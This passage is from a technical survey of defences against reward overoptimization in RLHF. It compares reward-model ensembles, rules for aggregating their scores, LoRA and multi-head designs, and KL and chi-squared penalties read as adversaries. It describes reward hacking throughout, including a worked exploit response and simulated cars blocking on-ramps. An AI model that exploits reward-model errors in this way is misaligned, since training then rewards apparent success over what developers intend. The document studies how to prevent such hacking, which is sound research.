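$$P(r\mid D)\;\propto\;P(r)\prod_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

This posterior is a distribution over reward functions, whereas the one in the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty is over responses. Each training run finds one function that makes the product of prior and likelihood large, so several runs give several plausible functions. If these functions were true samples from the posterior, the share of ensemble members that score a response low would estimate the probability that it deserves a low score.

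Ensemble members are only loosely like samples from a Bayesian posterior, because training searches for a function that fits well rather than drawing functions in proportion to their probability. The prior is implicit in the pretrained model and the training procedure, and members that share a pretrained model tend to extrapolate in similar ways. Gleave and Irving found that their ensemble's combined predictions were well calibrated, meaning that the predicted probabilities matched how often people made each choice. But the uncertainty estimated from the members' disagreement correlated only weakly with the model's actual errors. Gleave and Irving suspect that the shared pretrained model made the members too similar.

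Even perfect samples from the posterior would miss some errors. If labelers consistently favour a bad feature, such as copied sentences, more comparisons concentrate the posterior on reward models that score the feature highly.

Five members are also very few for estimating a spread. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that with $K$ samples from a normal distribution, the typical relative error of the estimated variance is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$. This error is 71% for five members, and reducing it to 20% would take 51.

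### Rules for combining the scores

Let $r_1,\dots,r_K$ be the members' scores for one response, with mean $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Five rules are common:

| Rule | Combined score | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\mu$ | The members' errors mostly cancel |
| Median | The middle score | Most members are roughly right |
| Worst-case aggregation | $\min_i r_i$ | At least one member does not overrate the response |
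| Mean minus standard deviation | $\mu-\sigma$ | The spread of scores is about as large as the likely error |
| Uncertainty-weighted aggregation | $\mu-\lambda\sigma^2$ | The uncertainty is roughly normally distributed, and λ suits the scale of the reward |

Averaging the members' scores reduces noise. If their errors are independent and equally large, averaging five members cuts the error variance to a fifth. But the mean is not pessimistic, because pessimism means scoring a response below its expected reward when that reward is uncertain, and the mean deducts nothing when members disagree. If one member in five overrates a response by 10 points, the mean rises by 2, and training can exploit that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the general point that maximizing expected reward over a distribution of reward functions is the same as maximizing their mean, so the uncertainty does not affect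 the plan.

The median is not reliably pessimistic either. It removes the influence of a few extreme scores, whether they are too high or too low.

Worst-case aggregation has no coefficient to tune, but it tends to give lower scores as the ensemble grows, even if the new members are no worse than the old ones. With normally distributed scores, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of five is 1.16 below, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

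The two rules that subtract a measure of spread respond differently to the scale of the reward. If all scores double, the standard deviation doubles but the variance quadruples, so λ in the variance rule has to halve to keep the same balance. But uncertainty-weighted aggregation has a firmer theoretical basis, because Hahami and colleagues show that it gives exactly the right pessimistic score under a normal distribution, with λ determined by the KL coefficient.

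### The three-response example with five reward models

In the earlier example, response A was passable, B was better, and C exploited an error in the reward model, which scored C at 6 although its true reward was −2. Suppose that five reward models score the same responses as follows:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
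| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 | −3 | 6 | 22 |

The models nearly agree on B. On C, four of them make the same kind of error and model 5 is roughly right. The best policy at β = 1 follows from the same formula as before, with the combined score in place of the single reward:

| Rule | Score of B | Score of C | P(C) | Expected true reward |
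|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.257 | −0.342 |
| Median | 1.00 | 8.00 | 0.718 | −1.372 |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 1.00 | 3.80 | 0.037 | 0.148 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | −3.00 | below 0.001 | 0.197 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.86 | 1.31 | 0.003 | 0.199 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.99 | −5.00 | below 0.001 | 0.228 |

The mean gives the same policy as the single reward model. The median is much worse, because the only accurate score for C is the lowest and the median doesn't depend on how low it is. The minimum gives an expected true reward of about 0.20, compared with 0.118 for the best β tried with a single reward model.

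That comparison understates the difference. With the single reward model, lowering β below about 2.6 reduced the expected true reward. With the ensemble minimum, B has the highest score, so weakening the KL penalty raises the expected true reward, to 0.353 at β = 0.5 and 0.730 at β = 0.25.

At λ = 0.5, uncertainty-weighted aggregation comes close to the 0.230 that a perfectly accurate reward would give, but it does so by scoring C at −5, lower than any of the five models did. Hahami and colleagues object to such scores because no weighted average of the models' scores could produce them. In this example, C's score falls below all five models' scores whenever λ is above 0.41. The low score is harmless for C, which is a bad response, but the method would penalize a good response just as heavily if the models disagreed about it as much.

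The ensemble's gain depends entirely on model 5. Without it, the lowest score for C is 6, and taking the minimum gives an expected true reward of −0.364, slightly worse than a single reward model. If all five models score C between 5.8 and 6.2, the result is −0.304, which removes almost all of the ensemble's advantage. If each newly trained model had an 80% chance of overrating C and the errors were independent, all five would overrate it 33% of the time, and all ten members of a larger ensemble would do so 11% of the time. Models that share a pretrained model probably make correlated errors, so adding members would help less.

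A single bad member can also make the ensemble undervalue a good response. If one model scored B at −3 by mistake, taking the minimum would suppress B as much as C. The expected true reward would then be about 0.005, well below the reference policy's 0.097.

### One minimum per response or one for the whole policy

Worst-case aggregation takes the minimum separately for each response. Developers could instead average each member's scores over all the policy's responses and use the lowest of those averages. Taking the minimum response by response is at least as strict:

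$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\min_i r_i(x,y)\Big]\;\le\;\min_i\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_i(x,y)\big]$$

Suppose that a policy gives two responses equally often. One member scores them 1 and 3, and another scores them 3 and 1. Both members have an average of 2, but the minimum for each response is 1, so the stricter version gives the policy a value of 1. (In the three-response example the two versions agree, because model 5 gives the lowest score to both B and C.)

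Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the corresponding options for their robot and found that taking a separate minimum at every step was much more robust than taking one minimum for the whole route. They suggest this is because the robot has only a limited set of sampled rewards. With one minimum for the whole route, a single sample must give low scores to every dangerous kind of terrain, whereas with a minimum at every step, one sample can supply the low score for lava and another the low score for a different danger. The same reasoning favours taking the minimum separately for each response in a five-member ensemble, where different members may correctly give low scores to different exploits.

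### Giving the scores a common zero

Most of these rules compare scores from different reward models, but Bradley-Terry training does not make those scores comparable. The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so it fixes the scale of the scores but stays the same if any constant is added to all of a model's scores for a prompt. This constant can differ across prompts and models.

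Suppose model 5 adds 20 to all its scores in the example, giving 20 for A, 20.8 for B and 17 for C. It still ranks C last by the same margin, and its training loss is unchanged. But its scores are now the highest for every response, so they never affect the minimum. The policy is the same as it would be without model 5, with an expected true reward of −0.364.

Uncertainty-weighted aggregation does even worse. Model 5 is closer to the other models on C, which it scores 17, than on A or B, so the variance is now only 14 for C but 64 for A and 62 for B. With λ = 0.5, the combined scores are −28 for A, −26 for B and +3 for C, so the policy would give C, the exploit, almost every time. Only the mean avoids this problem, because the extra 20 points raise it by 4 for every response, which doesn't change the best policy.

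Eisenstein and colleagues solve the problem by adding a small term to the training loss for each pair:

$$-\log P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l)\;+\;\eta\,\big(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l)\big)^2$$

If a model scores a pair of responses at 7 and 5, the sum is 12 and the extra term is 144η. Scores of 1 and −1 express the same preference and make the extra term zero. All the members therefore learn to centre their scores for a prompt on zero, so zero comes to represent the typical quality of the compared responses. The coefficient η has to be small because, when the data include every pairing of three responses to a prompt, the three sums can be zero only if all the scores are zero. A large η would therefore erase the preferences.

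The choice of zero also determines what a pessimistic policy favors when the scores are very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues faced the same problem with their robot and tried several reference points. When they set the starting position's reward to zero in every sampled reward function, the robot tended to stay there if the samples disagreed strongly about everything else. Response A in the three-response example corresponds to this starting position.

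Reward models that learn from labels on single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, do not have this arbitrary additive constant, so developers can combine their scores directly. For models trained on comparisons, *RewardUQ* (2026), a survey and experimental comparison of ways to estimate reward uncertainty, calls centring a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Without it, a large standard deviation across the ensemble may reflect only differences in the models' constants.

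### How much the rule matters in practice

The choice of rule determines the result in the three-response example, but it has often made little difference in experiments. In Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n tests, the mean was usually the best rule or close to it. The minimum was worse than the alternatives overall, although the more conservative rules did slightly better on Reddit summaries when the reward models were small. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, likewise found that the mean did about as well as a lower confidence bound, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. They used a three-member ensemble and a 7-billion-parameter policy.

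These best-of-n tests applied fairly light optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues drew at most 64 responses, or about 3.2 nats, and Zhang and colleagues at most 200, or about 4.3 nats. Coste and colleagues went to 8.4 nats and found that, when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, averaging the reward models' scores allowed overoptimization that the pessimistic rules prevented. Pessimism matters most for responses that are rare under the reference policy and that the reward models score differently, and a small sample seldom contains them.

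### What an ensemble costs

An ensemble of K complete reward models takes K times the training and memory of one, but the reward models can be small. In Coste and colleagues' main experiments, each had 44 million parameters, so all five together were less than a sixth the size of the 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They point out that a larger reward model would also reduce overoptimization, but pretraining one takes much more compute than fine-tuning several copies of an existing model. A pretrain ensemble loses that advantage, though others can reuse the 15 pretrained models that Eisenstein and colleagues released.

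Best-of-n also requires compute to score very many responses. Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with the proxy and gold models, which took about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors, or 0.2 seconds per response.

Memory becomes the main obstacle with larger reward models. Five 7-billion-parameter models take up 70 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and PPO also needs the policy and the reference policy in memory. Zhang and colleagues could use three complete reward models of this size for best-of-n but couldn't load them all during PPO.

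### Several heads on one model

A reward model's last layer, or *head*, computes the score from a list of numbers that the language model beneath it produces. Ensemble members can share that language model, called the *backbone*, and have separate heads. If the backbone has M parameters and each head has L, an ensemble of K members has M + K × L parameters instead of K × (M + L). For a 7-billion-parameter model, each extra head adds only a few thousand parameters.

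Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, compared three reward heads on one shared backbone with three complete reward models of 1.3 billion parameters. Both ensembles used the minimum of their three rewards. After PPO, they reached similar gold reward, averaged over three seeds. The complete models each needed three passes through the training data, nine in total, while the shared model needed one.

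Ahmed and colleagues used three ensemble members because, they said, earlier work had found no benefit from four or five. But the work they cite, by Coste and colleagues, reported a noticeable gap between three members and four, and little change from four to five. Ahmed and colleagues may therefore have compared their multi-head model with a weaker ensemble than they could have built.

Reward heads that share a backbone can differ only in how they score the features the backbone represents. If the backbone produces the same vector for an exploit and a good answer, each head gives both the same score, and no rule for combining the heads' scores can separate them.

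### Low-rank adapters

Giving each ensemble member its own adapters, as well as its own head, lets the members differ inside the backbone too. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 parameters, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W.

Zhang and colleagues found that adapters alone worked poorly because the backbone had never learned to predict rewards. So they first trained the whole backbone with several heads on one set of comparisons, then trained the adapters on another. In best-of-n tests judged by GPT-4, this method did as well as an ensemble of complete models. After PPO, it did better than separate heads. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, adapters scored 4.35 and heads 4.20, with margins of error of 0.12 and 0.10, so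 that difference could easily be due to chance.

Adapters can also be too similar. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, trained five adapters and measured their disagreement as the policy moved away from the reference policy. The disagreement rose quickly over the first 50 nats of KL divergence, which made it hard to distinguish good responses from those of overoptimized policies at 50 to 100 nats.

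To remedy this, Zhai and colleagues add a training term that rewards variety among the members. They stack the members' A matrices into one tall matrix and add up its singular values, which measure how far the matrix extends in each independent direction. They divide this sum by the overall size of the matrix so that enlarging the weights does not increase the term. For two members with one row each, the ratio is 1 if the rows point the same way and 1.41 if they are perpendicular. With this term, disagreement increased gradually during optimization. The ensemble's trainable parameters amounted to only 1.25% of those in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.53% of those in a 350-million-parameter model, but computing the singular values slowed training. They also report that accuracy on the larger model rose slightly, from 71.0% to 72.0%.

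*RewardUQ* tested several of these designs on models of up to 32 billion parameters, but tested adapters only up to 4 billion because of the compute they require. No design was consistently best. Separate heads on a frozen backbone did well if the backbone was a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs, and poorly if it was a general language model. Adapters depended less on the choice of backbone. *RewardUQ* measured accuracy and calibration on fixed comparisons and did no reinforcement learning, so its rankings may not hold when a policy is optimized against the reward model and can exploit its errors.

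### Averaging the weights

Developers can also average the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models into one model, as Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024. Scoring a response then takes no more computation than with a single reward model, although developers still have to train every member. Hahami and colleagues note that this improves robustness but loses information about the distribution of rewards. In the three-response example, the averaged model would give C one score, which wouldn't show that the original scores ranged from −3 to 10. The pessimistic rules can't be applied without the separate scores, so weight averaging is closer to taking the mean.

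### Current uses

In papers from 2024 and 2025, researchers use reward uncertainty, often estimated with ensembles, for more than lowering the reward. According to *RewardUQ*, some discard uncertain responses from training, and others use uncertainty to choose which new comparisons to send to human labelers. Results for the second use are mixed, and Gleave and Irving's ensemble did no better than random selection at choosing comparisons. These research experiments give little evidence of how often companies use ensembles to train the models they release.

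Another way to use the uncertainty is to send a response to a stronger language model for judgement when the reward model is uncertain about it, as in work from 2026 cited by Hahami and colleagues. This takes more compute for each uncertain response, but a good response unlike the reward model's training data can still earn a high reward, which it would not under pessimism.

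## When pessimism and distance penalties coincide

One can derive both reward-model ensembles and KL penalties from the same kind of problem, which is to find the policy that does best when an imagined adversary chooses the reward from a set of possible rewards. Worst-case aggregation already has this form, since taking the minimum amounts to letting the adversary pick which ensemble member scores each response. Rewriting a distance penalty in this form takes some algebra.

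### The KL penalty as a hedge

Suppose that an adversary sees the policy and then subtracts an amount $\Delta(y)$ from the proxy reward of each response $y$. (The formulas leave out the prompt, which stays the same throughout.) The adversary has a limited budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}\right]\le 1$$

The average is exactly 1 when the adversary changes no rewards, so the adversary can lower one reward only by raising another. Large reductions are possible only for responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The reward for a response with reference probability $p$ can fall by at most $\beta\log(1/p)$, which is 6.9β for a one-in-a-thousand response and 13.8β for a one-in-a-million response.

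Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that the most this adversary can take from a policy is exactly the KL penalty. To see why, let $q(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}$. The budget means that $q$ sums to at most 1, so

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\Delta(y)]=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\right]\ge 0$$

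The two sides are zero only when $q$ equals $\pi$, which gives the worst-case reduction:

$$\Delta(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The adversary lowers the reward of every response the policy gives more often than the reference policy does, and raises the reward of every response the policy gives less often. Maximizing the penalized objective is therefore the same as maximizing expected reward after the adversary has reduced it as much as the budget allows.

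At the best policy, every response ends up with the same reduced reward. This takes two lines, starting from the formula $\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$:

$$\begin{aligned}\Delta(y)&=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=r(y)-\beta\log Z\\ r(y)-\Delta(y)&=\beta\log Z\end{aligned}$$

In the earlier example with a passable response A, a better response B and an exploit C, the numbers at β = 1 are:

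| Response | Proxy reward | Worst-case reduction | Reduced reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.453 | 0.453 |
| B | 1 | 0.547 | 0.453 |
| C | 6 | 5.547 | 0.453 |

Game theorists call this an indifference condition. Once the adversary has changed the reward, the policy gains nothing by shifting probability from one response to another. The usual implementation of PPO already trains on this reduced reward, so it already trains against this adversary. Brekelmans and colleagues use the indifference condition to check whether a trained policy is optimal. In their gridworld, an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water, until the agent has no reason to prefer any direction.

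If the proxy's errors fit within the budget, the policy's value on the penalized objective is a lower bound on its expected true reward.

The errors in the three-response example exceed the adversary's budget. The proxy overrates C by 8 and is right about A and B, so at β = 1 the average in the budget is 0.999 + 0.001$e^8$, or 3.98, which is above the limit of 1. Even if the adversary used its whole budget on C, it could lower C's reward by only 6.9. A larger β doesn't bring these errors within the budget either, because the average is always above 1 when a proxy overrates some responses and underrates none.

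A weaker guarantee still holds. Subtracting the same constant from every error brings the errors back within the budget, so the expected true reward is at least the penalized objective minus β times the logarithm of the average. At β = 1 this lower bound is 0.453 − 1.381 = −0.928, which is too low to be useful. At β = 4 it is 0.124 − 0.025 = 0.099, so the stronger penalty does protect the policy here, but it guarantees a gain of only about 0.002 over the reference policy's true reward of 0.097.

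Brekelmans and colleagues derive an adversary for a family of divergences, and they cite work that does so for any convex penalty. The derivation therefore doesn't show that KL divergence is the right penalty. Each penalty protects against its own set of errors, so the choice between penalties depends on which errors reward models make.

The effect of a KL penalty depends on the reference policy. An entropy bonus gives the same best policy as a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy, under which every string of tokens is equally likely. Almost all strings are gibberish, so an entropy bonus alone could not keep Ziegler and colleagues' text readable.

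### Proxies that are right about ordinary responses

The KL adversary's budget has no obvious connection to how reward models go wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues instead start by describing which errors to expect, then derive a penalty from that description.

Their premise is that people choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. In a traffic simulation, for example, a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers, and the true goal is short journeys. Average speed is a sensible proxy because, under ordinary human driving, journeys are shorter when speeds are higher. But a policy trained to maximize average speed makes its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while the drivers stuck behind those cars wait indefinitely.

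Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require only that the proxy reward and the true reward be correlated under the reference policy. Write $t(y)$ for the true reward and $\rho$ for the correlation:

$$\rho=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r]}{\sigma_r}\cdot\frac{t(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[t]}{\sigma_t}\right]>0$$

Here $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_t$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards over the reference policy's responses. A reward model that predicts well on responses like its training data should meet this condition if the training responses came from the reference policy.

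The definition allows very large errors on rare responses, because these hardly affect the correlation. At ρ = 0.7, the true reward of a one-in-a-million response can be roughly 700 standard deviations away from the value predicted from the proxy. Earlier work on robust reinforcement learning often assumed that the proxy was within a fixed distance of the true reward everywhere, an assumption Laidlaw and colleagues reject as unrealistic. They count a policy as reward hacking only if optimizing the proxy leaves it with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

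Let $G_r$ be the policy's gain in expected proxy reward over the reference policy, measured in units of $\sigma_r$, and let $G_t$ be its gain in expected true reward in units of $\sigma_t$. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G_t\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(G_r-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right),\qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]-1$$

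The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. It enters the bound through the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which implies that moving from the reference policy to the new one can change the average of any quantity by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of its standard deviations. On a standardized scale, the proxy is ρ times the true reward plus an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The error can therefore account for at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$ of the proxy gain, and the rest must be ρ times the true gain.

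For a given ρ, maximizing this bound means maximizing the proxy reward minus $\sigma_r\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The belief about which rewards are possible therefore acts as a distance penalty. The penalty's weight measures the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, so it is zero for a perfect proxy.

### The exact worst case

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is not the exact worst case. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, let an adversary pick any reward that has correlation ρ with the proxy, and then look for the policy with the best worst-case result. They fix the mean and spread of the possible rewards under the reference policy, which doesn't affect which policy is best. For any given policy, the adversary's best choice has a closed form, and it leaves the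 policy with a true gain of

$$\min G_t=\rho\,G_r-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-G_r^2}$$

Liu and colleagues derive this with Lagrange multipliers, but it also follows from reversing the previous argument. The true reward is now ρ times the proxy plus an error uncorrelated with the proxy, and the adversary controls only the error. The policy's movement in the direction of the proxy accounts for $G_r^2$ of its chi-squared divergence, and the adversary can exploit only the remaining divergence.

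Unlike the KL penalty, this penalty can be zero even when the policy differs from the reference. If the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a straight-line function of the proxy reward, the second square root is zero, and every possible reward gives the same gain, $\rho\,G_r$. The penalty is positive when the ratio is not such a function, for example when the policy concentrates sharply on a few high-scoring responses.

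The two formulas give different numbers, but they are positive for exactly the same policies. Let $c=G_r/\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which is the correlation between the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the proxy reward under the reference policy. A little algebra shows that, for a policy with a positive proxy gain, either formula guarantees an improvement in true reward when

$$c^2+\rho^2>1$$

A proxy with ρ = 0.9 needs $c$ above 0.44, and one with ρ = 0.4 needs $c$ above 0.92.

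The condition also explains why light optimization with a KL penalty is fairly safe. When β is large, the best policy's ratio $e^{r/\beta}/Z$ is nearly linear in the reward, so $c$ is close to 1 and even a weak proxy is good enough. As β falls, the ratio becomes less linear, the highest-scoring responses dominate, and $c$ drops.

In the three-response example, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.71 under the reference policy. The best policies under a KL penalty give these changes in expected true reward:

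| β | Chi-squared divergence | c | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Exact worst case | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 65.5 | 0.56 | −0.478 | −0.439 | −0.439 |

Both formulas turn negative at a β of about 1.7, which is where the policy's true reward falls below the reference policy's.

The actual change equals the worst case here only because the example is so small. With three responses, just two rewards have the required mean, spread and correlation. One is the true reward, in which C is bad, and the adversary picks it. In the other, C is worth 9.5, A 0.06 and B 0.30. With more responses, infinitely many rewards meet the requirements, and the actual change is usually better than the worst case.

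### The support condition and the choice of ρ

Both results require the policy to stay within the reference policy's support, meaning that it never gives a response that has zero probability under the reference policy. A correlation measured under the reference policy provides no information about those responses, so their true reward could be arbitrarily low.

Language models usually meet the support condition, but the guarantee weakens as the chi-squared divergence grows, and it becomes too weak to be useful long before the policy leaves the support. A policy that always gives the same response, one with probability $p$ under the reference model, has a chi-squared divergence of $1/p-1$. This is 999 for a one-in-a-thousand response and about a billion for a one-in-a-billion response.

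A harder practical problem is that nobody knows ρ. Liu and colleagues suggest collecting true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's responses, calculating the correlation, and using the lower end of its confidence interval as the value of ρ.

This would usually fail in the three-response example. The exploit, C, is dangerous because it is rare, but its rarity also means that a sample of 100 responses has a 90% chance of not containing it. The proxy is perfectly accurate on A and B, so without C in the sample, the estimated correlation would be exactly 1 and the penalty would vanish.

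When no estimate of ρ is available, Liu and colleagues recommend starting from a moderate value. In their traffic simulation and a gridworld about watering tomatoes, policies trained with ρ at 0.3 or 0.4 were most robust across a range of assumed correlations. Higher values made the policy rely too much on the proxy, and in the gridworld a value of 0.1 made it too cautious.

They also tested the method on a language model, using a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. The reference policy scored 15.97 on the larger model. Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared penalty raised this to 16.51, the max-min method to 16.32 and a reward-model ensemble to 16.12. The ensemble reached the highest proxy reward of the three, so less of its proxy gain carried over to the larger model.

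The comparison between the two penalties is not quite fair, because Liu and colleagues chose the chi-squared penalty's setting by its true reward, which a developer could not observe, and the max-min setting by its worst-case score. The max-min method did better on worst-case reward, the quantity it optimizes. The experiment included only one ensemble baseline, so it is weak evidence about ensembles in general.

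### One formula for the ensemble rules

Hahami and colleagues apply the adversary to the ensemble itself. Instead of a single score, they give each response a probability distribution $p$ over possible rewards. An adversary may replace $p$ with another distribution $Q$, but pays β for every nat of KL divergence between them. The result is an *effective reward*, a single number that can take the place of the reward model's score:

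$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

The algebra is the same as for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the sign of the reward reversed. The adversary multiplies each possible reward's probability by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescales, so low rewards become more probable.

For an ensemble of $K$ reward models, $p$ gives each member's score a probability of $1/K$. Three of the usual rules for combining scores then follow from the one formula. When β is large compared with the spread of the scores, expanding the exponential and the logarithm gives

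$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\cdots$$

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores, and $\kappa_3$ measures how lopsided they are (it is negative when a few scores lie far below the rest). As β grows, every term after the first vanishes and leaves the mean. Keeping the first two terms gives uncertainty-weighted aggregation with

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{2\beta}$$

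If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, all the later terms are zero and this rule is exact.

At the other extreme, when β is small, the lowest score dominates the average of $e^{-r/\beta}$. The effective reward lies between the lowest score and the lowest score plus $\beta\log K$, so as β approaches zero it approaches the minimum, which is worst-case aggregation. The choice among the three rules therefore determines how far the adversary may move from equal weights on the ensemble's members.

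### Ten members, two of them alarmed

Suppose eight members of a ten-member ensemble give a response a score of 2, and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance (dividing by ten) is 1.44.

| β | Effective reward | Variance rule, λ = 1/(2β) | Adversary's weight on the two low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 83% |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.48 | over 99.9% |

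At β = 10 the adversary can barely shift the weights, and both rules stay close to the mean. At β = 0.25 it puts almost all the weight on the two low scores. The variance rule then gives −1.48, which is below every member's score. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could have a mean that low. In this example, the variance rule falls below every score whenever β is below 0.3.

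The variance rule can also be too lenient. At β = 1 it gives 0.68, while the exact answer is 0.43, because the variance doesn't show that the unusual scores are all low. The rule becomes too harsh when β falls below about 0.4.

The exact formula also does well with the five reward models from the previous section, which scored the exploit C at 10, 9, 8, 6 and −3. At β = 1 it gives C an effective reward of −1.39, which is the lowest score plus log 5. The resulting policy's expected true reward is 0.228, the same as with the variance rule at λ = 0.5, but the exact formula doesn't push C's effective reward below all five models' scores, as the variance rule does.

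Even so, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles. When β is small, a single low score determines the exact formula's result, and estimates from a few members are too high on average. The recommendation warrants some caution because the normal approximation is worst when most members score a response highly and a few score it low, which is the split one would hope to see when a policy has found an exploit. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the default in training.

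### Uncertainty can also raise the score

The same framework has a second branch, in which uncertainty makes a response more attractive. It comes from the Bayesian account of the KL penalty, where $e^{r/\beta}$ serves as the probability that a response is acceptable. If the reward is uncertain, the natural step is to average this probability over the possible rewards, which gives

$$\tilde r_{\mathrm{opt}}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]$$

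For a normal distribution this equals $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so higher variance now raises the response's score. The ten-member example gives 1.47 at β = 10, 1.79 at β = 1 and 1.94 at β = 0.25, all above the mean of 1.4.

With a single reward model, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, before rescaling. With ten members, there are ten such factors to combine. At β = 1, the factor is 7.39 for eight members and 0.37 for the other two. The optimistic branch uses the ordinary average of the ten factors, 5.99. Mean aggregation uses their geometric mean, 4.06. The pessimistic branch uses their harmonic mean, 1.53, which a few small factors pull down sharply.

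Probability theory alone therefore doesn't justify pessimism. A Bayesian who accepts $e^{r/\beta}$ as the chance that a response is acceptable should be optimistic. Hahami and colleagues call this the optimal use of an uncertain reward if robustness is not a concern. The case for pessimism is that optimization exploits the reward model's mistakes, so an uncertain response that training has made common is more likely to be overrated than one picked at random, but this claim needs evidence from training.

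### One coefficient for two jobs

The default λ = 1/(2β) seems to remove a setting that developers would otherwise have to tune, but only because the derivation uses β for two penalties. One penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy, and the other penalizes the adversary for moving away from the ensemble's distribution over rewards. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients need not be equal and set them equal for simplicity. If the adversary's coefficient is $c'\beta$ instead, the default becomes λ = 1/(2$c'$β), and developers have to choose $c'$ as well as β.

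Because λ is tied to β, a developer who halves β to let the policy move farther also doubles λ. Ziegler and colleagues' setting of β = 0.1, with rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1, would imply λ = 5, and their β = 0.03 would imply λ of about 17. If the members' scores for a response had a standard deviation of 0.3, the deduction would be 0.45 with β = 0.1 and 1.5 with β = 0.03.

Relying more on the ensemble when the distance penalty is weaker makes some sense. But the right amount of pessimism depends on how well the members' disagreement matches their real errors, which β does not measure. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may have worked in earlier experiments partly because it made up for poorly calibrated disagreement. With λ fixed by the formula, calibration becomes essential. It may be hard to achieve, since Gleave and Irving found only a weak correlation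 between their ensemble's disagreement and its errors.

### Which rewards count as possible

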